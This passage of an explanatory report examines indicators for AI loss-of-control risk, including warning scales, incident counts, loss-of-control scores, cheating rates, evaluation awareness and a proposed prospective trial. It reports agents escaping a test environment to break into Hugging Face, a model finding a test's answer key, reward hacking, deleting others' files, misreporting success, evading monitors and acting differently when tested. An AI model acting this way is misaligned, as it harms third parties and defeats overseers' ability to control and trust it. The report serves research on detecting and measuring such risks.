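The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed warning levels that depend on the kind of evidence as well as the amount. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Their "indicators" are kinds of behaviour rather than numbers, and they call a documented case of one an "indication". There are seven:

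- Scheming: secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get around human control
- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond those allowed
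- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates

The levels, published in February 2026, run from 0 to 5.

| Level | Evidence required, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
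| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that incidents are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

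Such a scale helps officials and engineers discuss the same evidence, but it doesn't include the probability of a Level 4 event within a year of reaching Level 2. Without that forecast, nobody can check afterwards whether an early warning was right.

### Did anything rise before the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in is a useful test because it was more serious than nearly everything in the Observatory's count, and the warning levels were already public. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get a better result on the hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the two companies identified them as OpenAI's on 21 July. A later reconstruction found that the agents had taken about 17,600 actions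 over four and a half days.

There was no official warning level before the event, and in February Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to take a formal position on the current level. But they wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments and in real use, which meets the description of Level 2. In August, the institute assessed the break-in, the Anthropic incidents and a third set of cases from the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2. The February evidence therefore best fits the same level the institute chose after the break-in.

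Someone else could reasonably have chosen Level 3 on either date. Before the break-in, the Observatory had recorded hundreds of incidents across different products, many with similar patterns. Afterwards, the institute found two indicators in the break-in, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. Two indicators in the same system is one of the conditions for Level 3, but the institute chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all involved the same indicator. If informed readers can disagree by a whole level, the scale has no clear threshold for an alarm.

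The description of the levels also has no rule for lowering the level. Like the earthquake alarm that is always on, a Level 2 warning that started in February and never ended would have "caught" the break-in, but also any other later event.

In June, just before the break-in, the Observatory's count was about half what it had been in February and March. An alarm set to sound at each new record would have sounded by early March but not in June.

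The 30 days to 7 August had about 33 more incidents than the calendar month of July. Both periods include 9 to 31 July, so the first seven days of August must have had about 33 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The count was therefore higher after the publicity than at the start of July. This fits the idea that publicity led people to post more, but worse behaviour would produce the same pattern. These totals don't show whether the rise began before 16 July, but daily counts would.

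The Observatory was also unlikely to provide warning of this break-in, because it leaves out experiments and the break-in started in one. The more relevant signs were inside OpenAI. According to the institute, OpenAI reported that earlier models had met the same obstacle and stopped, and that its agents had worked together on planning the attack in early May. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar signs led to nothing, so these may seem like clearer warnings in hindsight than they were at the time.

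One count, of disclosed software flaws, did rise beforehand. In June it was already three times the old record, and the agents needed the ability to find flaws. But the companies had announced that ability in April, and Epoch AI notes that experts' assessments and tests of hacking skill had also suggested that models could carry out such an attack. The flaw count therefore probably added little to what people already knew. It is also only one example, and it was chosen after the event.

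### Testing an escalation framework on known incidents

Other researchers have asked which incidents deserve an urgent response, which is a different task from predicting the next one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within the framework's scope?
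3. Is it on a short list of emergencies that need action even before any harm, such as a developer losing control of a model?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What harm did it cause, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Could it cause permanent damage across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems?

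The framework labels an incident "escalate" if it needs an international response, "alert" if it calls for shared information or support, and "discard" otherwise. Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten known incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hacking with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
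| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

The exercise showed that rules that judge incidents one at a time can understate their combined severity. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole pattern at 4 or 5. Their fourth criterion accounts for such cases by grouping incidents with a common cause.

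Knowing the outcomes may still have influenced the results. Escalation for severity requires a rating of at least 4. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached that level once they grouped the incidents, but that neither case reached 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. The final rating must therefore have involved some judgement, and the assessors already knew that regulators had treated the harm as severe.

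Tests like this can show whether a set of rules gives sensible answers and where it fails. Gomez and colleagues also asked what evidence was available at different times, which helps reduce look-ahead. But ten hand-picked cases can't show how many of the hundreds of minor incidents each month would also trigger an escalation, so they don't provide a false alarm rate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might have reached different conclusions.

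The Hugging Face break-in would probably trigger the third criterion, which covers loss of control by a developer. That would be correct, but it would come after the break-in, so the lead time for that event would be zero.

### Why count incidents anyway?

A single authentic case can show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory. Before the Observatory's study, much of the evidence for scheming came from experiments, and critics could argue that researchers had designed them to provoke it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found agents that got around restrictions and lied to their users during ordinary work. They found no examples of some other behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on tests, and they think only a test could reveal these. Even the authentic cases may be mistakes rather than scheming, because an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions.

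Counting can also be fast, because people often post about an incident within minutes, while the law can allow days to report it. A sudden cluster of posts about one product could prompt its developer to investigate, even if the count has no value as a forecast. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this with reporting near misses in aviation. The details of each case will probably be more useful than the total, as with nuclear near misses.

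In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for monitoring from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source investigation, and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate transcripts from users as highly valuable and highly feasible to collect. Outsiders can collect these transcripts without the cooperation of AI companies, which may have reasons not to publicise their failures.

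Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most useful records are private. They also note that nobody has validated their methods on a real loss of control, since there had been no confirmed case when they wrote in June 2026. Shaffer Shane advised them throughout, so their support for the Observatory's approach isn't fully independent.

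The argument for starting to count incidents early is still sound. A researcher who wants to know in 2028 whether incidents rose before a disaster will need counts that began before the disaster and used the same method throughout. Verma (December 2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

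Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies could report how often a harmful behaviour occurs and raise an alarm when the rate departs from its usual range. Banks handle fraud in a similar way, expecting some every month and acting when losses exceed a limit set in advance. The proposal would require agreed definitions and continuous data from several companies, neither of which exists yet.

The Observatory could improve its indicator with data it already has by tracking the share of incidents that score 7 or more instead of the total number. In the first five months, that share was 30 of 698, or about 4 per cent. If use of agents doubled and nothing else changed, severe and minor incidents would both double, so the share would stay the same. At 300 incidents a month, about 13 would normally score 7 or more, so a doubling of the share would probably be visible within a month or two. The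 share could still mislead if publicity made people more willing to post severe cases than minor ones.

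## Do AI test scores predict failures in use?

Some AI test scores give a useful forecast of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary conversations, but nobody has shown that any score predicts a rare, serious failure. OpenAI has compared forecasts for its own models with what happened after release, and many of the forecasts were close. A "loss-of-control" score had a correlation of 0.84 with simulated failures.

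### The loss-of-control score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, claim "prospective predictive validity" for a score meant to show how close an AI model is to escaping human control. They argue that an escape requires three things at once: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, and measure them with 29 tasks. Averaging the aspects gives each factor a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the product:

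score = motive × capability × evasion

The score multiplies three factors, so a model with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.12, and a model with no harmful motive would score zero however capable it is. The real scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They are not probabilities, so 0.12 doesn't mean a 12 per cent chance of losing control.

Huang and colleagues then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure if the model carried out a specified harmful action and a second model monitoring it did not catch the action.

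| Comparison of score and failure rate | Data points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for each model | 13 | 0.84 |
| Each model in each scenario | 260 | 0.57 |
| The same, within each of four groups of scenarios | 65 per group | 0.51 to 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.84 means the score accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation between models (0.84²), while a correlation of 0.57 means it accounts for about 32 per cent.

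Thirteen models are too few to pin down the higher figure. The usual way to find a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.84 and n = 13, z is 1.22 and its standard error is 0.32. Converting the limits back gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Even this is too narrow, because the models are not independent. Five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and all 13 come from only eight developers. If they held as much information as eight independent models, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.97.

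A larger problem is that Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the aspects they were scoring. Each scenario combines three aspects, one from each factor, and the scenario-level analysis uses the model's scores on those same three. So the correlation partly shows that models behave similarly in similar tests. The town's engineer could get such a result by overheating each transformer on a workbench, then simulating a hot evening on the same workbench. She would learn that her tests were consistent, but not whether they predicted blackouts in the town.

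The result still has some value because the score could easily have been a poor predictor. The scenarios were long tasks in which the model used software tools, while most of the 29 scoring tasks were questions or conversations. The score might help a developer choose which models to examine first. But the study was not a prospective test in the sense earthquake researchers use. Huang and colleagues specified in advance which actions would count as failures, but they set no alarm threshold and had no failures from real use. They acknowledge the need for more realistic simulations and point out that a real loss of control might become visible only when it was too late to stop.

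Huang and colleagues also argue that capability alone does not explain the result. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which they attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Among the most capable models, the overall score no longer rises steadily with capability. Models can also reach similar scores through different combinations of the three factors.

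These comparisons make it unlikely that capability is the whole explanation, but they don't measure how much the score adds to it. Andersen and Bondarenko measured this for VPIN by putting it in the same forecast as volume and volatility. Suppose that capability had a correlation of 0.8 with both the score and the failure rate. The correlation remaining after allowing for capability would be

(0.84 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.56

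With 13 models, the 95 per cent interval for that figure would just include zero.

Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reduce the three motives on which it had scored above 0.3. Its failure rate in the 400 cases fell from 32 to 25 per cent. Retraining it on all five motives did not lower the rate further and damaged its general abilities more. The higher-scoring motives therefore contributed to the failures, at least in the simulation.

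### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI researchers have come closer to a prospective test, though for more common failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) forecasts how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave.

1. Take past conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
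2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count the replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, count misbehaviour in real conversations in the same way.

The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast could have a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others.

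The benchmark forecast for each rate was the previous model's rate. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were more accurate than the benchmark for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. However, this comparison selects cases by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma, and a benchmark that predicts no change is bound to do badly when the change is large.

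The forecasts were more useful for predicting the direction of change, which that benchmark can't do. Of 13 large changes in the rate of forbidden content, the simulation predicted the direction of 12. Tests using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted 7, about as many as guessing would.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

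Rare failures are harder to predict. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 per cent.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method relies on the variation in a model's replies. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 10,000 attempts, so each query has a probability of producing the bad behaviour even if every reply so far has been safe. A few queries usually have much higher probabilities than the rest and account for most of the risk.

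Let pₙ be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests a simple pattern for the top of the range:

−ln(−ln pₙ) ≈ a + b × ln n

On a chart with these scales, the highest probabilities should lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The table uses invented results from a test of 1,000 queries, with a line through only two points to keep the arithmetic simple.

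| Queries (n) | Probability for the worst query in n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous information about chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for safety, and the method made them 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler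 method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ones.

Small probabilities also add up. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, although no single query looks dangerous.

The method's forecast can change with a different set of test queries, because only ten values determine the line. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a widely used model can receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so they did not check whether the forecasts hold when people start using a model in new ways.

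A cascading failure would break that last assumption. When one AI agent makes a mistake, other agents may receive it as input, and the original test would contain nothing like it. The agents' failures would also no longer be independent. Suppose each of the town's four transformers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given evening. If they fail independently, the chance of all four failing is 1 in 100 million. If the failure of one always overloads the rest, the chance is about 4 in 100. Records of how often each transformer fails under its normal load can't distinguish these two cases. Similarly, Jones and colleagues' method might predict how often a first failure will occur, but not how far it will spread.

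### Capability thresholds and key risk indicators

Developers also use test scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work, drawing on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and a "key control indicator" is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own.

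For example, a developer might measure the share of simulated network break-ins that a model completes and set a threshold of 50 per cent. Once a model passed it, the safeguards might have to block 99.9 per cent of requests for help with such attacks. (These numbers are invented.) If the safeguards fell short, the developer would pause development or release until they improved.

A model that crosses a capability threshold can do something dangerous, but it may never do it. A real break-in also requires someone to request it or the model to attempt it, and the safeguards to fail. The threshold is like the heat forecast in the blackout example, which came before every blackout but also before many evenings without one. A low capability score can therefore be more informative than a high one, if the test brings out everything the model can do.

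Thresholds are also hard to score as alarms. If a developer strengthens its safeguards after a model reaches a threshold and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have prevented the attack. Outsiders could check the developer's forecast only if it stated the probability of a defined failure within a fixed period, with the safeguards in place.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Many of the frameworks' thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so outsiders could disagree about whether a model had crossed them.

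The review covers what companies had written by December 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse. Some of the vagueness may also be unavoidable for now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. But a company could still improve a great deal by copying its competitors, since one that adopted the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

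### Do cheating rates predict worse behaviour?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

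| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent for similar tasks. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the broader claim that such cheating is a sign of more serious trouble when the stakes are higher. Nobody has yet tested that prediction by comparing these rates with later harm. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that cheating on a test can lead to real damage, but one case can't show that models with higher cheating rates do more damage.

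Training experiments give the claim some support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment with 8,993 tasks which, according to the title, found that cheating learned on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes ones. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But researchers taught these models to cheat, so the results don't show whether a model with a rate of 8 per cent is more dangerous than one with a rate of 4 per cent, which is what a buyer wants to know.

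Cheating rates also vary from one test to another. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models had rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity test and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs, compared with 3.4 per cent in an earlier audit of successful runs. Telling the models not to cheat, with increasingly strict instructions, reduced the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more.

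An average can hide this kind of variation. A model that always cheated in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would get the same 4 per cent score as a model that cheated 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The first model would be very unreliable for a user whose work resembled that one scenario, but harmless to other users.

Records of real use could provide a first test of these rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of them and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. Researchers could check whether models with high cheating rates do these things more often in such sessions.

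They would need more data, however. If the 8,600 sessions were divided equally among 20 models, each would have about nine serious cases of misrepresented success, and a model with half the rate would have about four. Chance could easily produce that difference. Misbehaviour in coding sessions is also only a proxy for disaster.

### When models recognise a test

All these scores depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful when a model can tell that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, then found the answer key and used it.

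Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the resulting gap as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. Rearranged, this gives

rate in use = rate in tests − gap

In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use will be at most 10 per cent. If the model schemes less when it recognises a test, the gap (the test rate minus the rate in use) is negative. With a gap of −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, so the claim is false even though the test rate was only half the claimed maximum.

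Running more tests and averaging the results can't reveal a gap between how a model behaves in obvious tests and in ordinary settings. One model might misbehave half the time in both, while another never misbehaves in obvious tests and always does in ordinary settings. Averaged over an equal mix of the two settings, both models would misbehave 50 per cent of the time. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that this problem holds in general and conclude that evaluators must measure the two settings separately.

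There is now strong evidence that models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Six groups of standard tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated continuations of real conversations | 5.1% |

Two of the six groups were private tests, and GPT-5.2 recognised about 99 per cent of those as tests too. Gray Swan keeps its tests private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this may not stop models from recognising a test.

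A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. It found them in about 26 per cent of problems from a well-known programming test and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Models mention their suspicions less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 per cent of the records from one set of safety tests, so anyone relying on a model's written reasoning will miss some cases.

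It is less certain that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments, on models with publicly available weights, in which adding or removing such reasoning had little or no effect on the answers.

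Recognising tests can reverse the ranking of models if it affects some models' behaviour more than others'. If it affected every model equally, it would do less harm to comparisons because the ranking would stay the same. Suppose one model cheats in 2 per cent of runs both in tests and in use, while another cheats in 1 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real tasks. The second model would get the better test score despite cheating more in use. A fall in cheating rates in tests from one generation to the next could also mean either that models have become more honest or that they have become better at spotting tests.

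This problem affects both the loss-of-control score and the failure rate, because the 29 tasks and the 400 simulated cases were all tests. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would have a low score and a low failure rate, which would strengthen the correlation while making both figures a poor guide to real use.

The table shows that simulated continuations avoid most of the signs that distinguish a test from real use. But ordinary conversations seldom contain situations that could lead to a disaster, and models most easily detect the tests that researchers design to create those situations.

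## How should an AI risk indicator be put on trial?

An AI risk indicator should be tested prospectively, with an outside body holding the forecasts and judges who haven't seen them deciding which failures happened. Such a trial is possible but slow. If ten developers had three serious incidents a year between them, it would take nearly three years to show that a good indicator beats chance, and about 19 years to show that it beats simple benchmarks. If incidents were ten times rarer, both would take ten times as long. Developers and regulators will therefore have to decide how to use indicators that nobody has validated.

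### The rules of the trial

The hypothetical indicator is the number of unauthorised actions that AI agents take per million sessions, measured each month for each of ten developers. An action is unauthorised if someone had told the agent not to take it, or if the agent got around a restriction to take it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Unauthorised actions per million sessions, which a fixed piece of software counts in a random sample of one million sessions |
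| Target event | An agent gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and reaches its private data or systems |
| Judges | Three security specialists with no ties to the developers, who never see the readings |
| Data cut-off | January's sessions, as supplied by 10 February; later corrections don't change the reading |
| Threshold | More than 60 per million |
| Lead-time window | The outside body seals the forecast by 14 February, and it covers events that begin in March |
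| Permitted alarms | 12 a year across all ten developers; any further alarms count as silence |
| Benchmarks | Total usage, model capability and last month's rate |
| Score | Brier score for every developer in every month, plus the share of events that an alarm preceded |
| End of first stage | Six months after the eighth event |

The target event adapts wording that OpenAI proposed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the state's AI safety law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The trial counts only cases in which an agent succeeded, because people could dispute what it could have done.

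The judges date each event by when the agent first broke in. Anthropic's review of its test runs found break-ins that had begun three months earlier, so the trial waits six months before the final count. If one flaw causes break-ins at several developers, the judges count them as one event.

The sample of sessions has to be large. If a developer's true rate were about 43 per million, as in Anthropic's review, a monthly sample of 100,000 sessions would give a reading above 60 per million about one month in seven by chance. With a million sessions, this would happen in less than 1 per cent of months.

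An alarm based on January's data gives developers two to six and a half weeks to act before an event in March. Every month has exactly one forecast per developer, so nobody can count an old alarm as a prediction of a later event.

Each benchmark helps prevent a different mistake. A developer with more sessions will have more break-ins even if its agents behave no worse than others'. More capable models may break in more often because they are better at it. If last month's rate predicts events as well as this month's, the indicator identifies developers who are always risky but doesn't detect changes in risk.

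Each month an outside body, perhaps a university or a national statistics office, seals two probabilities for each developer, one based only on the benchmarks and one that also uses the indicator. The formulas for calculating them will have to rest on judgement at first, because there are too few past events to estimate them from data.

The Brier scores will differ only slightly. Three events in 120 developer-months give a base rate of 2.5 per cent, and a constant forecast of 2.5 per cent would score 0.0244. An indicator that caught half the events with its 12 alarms a year would lower this to 0.0233. The scores are close because almost every month is uneventful, so both forecasts are nearly always close to right.

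### How long would it take?

The assumed base rate of three events a year is a guess. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but the judges might not count all of them. Even a year with three confirmed events would be compatible with a true rate between 0.6 and 8.8 a year.

Suppose a useful indicator would catch half of all events. A worthless one would catch about a tenth, because its alarms cover a tenth of the developer-months. The indicator passes the first stage if it catches at least three of eight events. A worthless indicator would pass 3.8 per cent of the time and a useful one 86 per cent.

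Beating the benchmarks is much harder. Suppose that forecasts from the benchmarks alone catch 40 per cent of events, and that adding the indicator raises this to 60 per cent with the same number of alarms. Suppose also that 30 per cent of events are caught only with the indicator and 10 per cent only without it. The other 60 per cent don't help to compare the two forecasts, because both catch them or both miss them. For an 80 per cent chance of showing the improvement, the trial would need about 23 events that only one forecast catches, and so about 58 events in all.

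| | Beats chance | Beats the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Events needed | 8 | about 58 |
| Time with ten developers | 32 months | 19 years |
| Developers needed to finish in three years | 9 | about 64 |
| Time if events are ten times rarer | 27 years | 190 years |
| Developers needed if events are ten times rarer | 89 | about 640 |

These are average times. There is a 45 per cent chance that fewer than eight events will happen in the first 32 months, so the trial should end after a fixed number of events rather than on a fixed date.

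The rarer event might be a break-in that spreads to at least three other organisations, which is closer to a cascading failure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades losses of control by how severely they affect people and how hard they are to interrupt. The judges could grade every break-in the same way, so later researchers can see whether the indicator does better or worse on the serious ones.

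A useful indicator's precision would also fall, from one correct alarm in eight with three events a year to one in 80 with three a decade. If a more selective indicator caught half of the rarer events while raising only about one alarm a year, catching one of three events would be enough to beat chance, and the first stage would take ten years instead of 27. But nobody knows whether agents' behaviour contains a signal that clear.

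### Warnings that people act on

A warning that people heed may prevent the event and then look like a false alarm. Over 32 months, a useful indicator would sound 32 alarms, and four of the eight events would follow them. If developers acted on every alarm and prevented three of those four events, the records would contain one hit and four misses. The prevented events would lower the measured hit rate from 50 to 20 per cent and make the indicator seem worthless.

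The outside body could avoid this by tossing a coin for each developer every month. If it lands heads, the body tells the developer whether the alarm has sounded. If it lands tails, the body keeps the forecast sealed until the month's events are known. Only the sealed months count towards the indicator's score, so the first stage takes 64 months instead of 32.

Comparing the months with disclosed alarms to those with sealed alarms would give some evidence on whether acting on an alarm helps. On the same assumptions, four events would follow the 32 sealed alarms and one would follow the 32 disclosed ones. But even if acting made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

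Withholding warnings is hard to defend if people could get hurt, so the outside body should report any dangerous action to the developer at once and seal only the monthly alarm. The developer may still prevent events by responding to those reports, or work out its own rate from its records.

### New models

The agents will also change during the trial. If developers release a major model every four months, a 32-month trial will cover eight generations and average one event per generation, which is far too few to test the indicator on each generation separately.

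The trial can instead test whether a rate above 60 is dangerous whichever model is running. The outside body would keep the threshold fixed, record which model took each action, and measure the old and new models side by side for a month after each release. If the rate jumped because the new model used its tools differently, researchers would at least see when it happened.

New models may also break rules in ways the counting software doesn't recognise. Each month, specialists could read a sample of the sessions that the software rated suspicious but didn't count. This would catch variations on familiar behaviour, but a completely new kind of action might not look suspicious. Success with past models is therefore only indirect evidence about the next one, and the result should have an expiry date.

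### Training towards the indicator

Once a low rate of unauthorised actions becomes valuable, developers have a reason to train their agents to achieve one. If the training stops those actions, the risk falls too, and the lower rate is correct. But agents may learn to avoid only the actions that the software counts, or to hide them.

A developer could also lower the rate without changing its agents. Suppose the agents take 70 unauthorised actions in a million sessions. If the developer adds a million trivial sessions, such as automatic checks of the time, the rate halves to 35 per million and the alarm stops. The rules should therefore count only sessions that real users start and that meet a minimum length.

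Looking less carefully would have the same effect. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a proposal from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR acknowledges that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks and suggests, among other things, sharing information through trusted intermediaries. In this trial, the outside body would run the counting software itself, inside the developers' systems, so that private conversations stay there.

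The outside body could also keep a second version of the software secret. If the public version's rate fell by half while the secret version's rate stayed the same, the developer would probably have trained towards the indicator. This protection weakens with time because developers may learn what the secret version detects. A model that goes undetected by one version after training may also go undetected by the other.

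### What data will the new laws provide?

Two US states will soon have official records of serious AI incidents, but the published summaries won't be enough to run this trial. The table draws on the text of California's *SB 53* (2025) and on law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of New York's RAISE Act, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 |
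| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public access to reports | None | None |
| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

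The biggest gap is in what counts as an incident. California's law has four categories:

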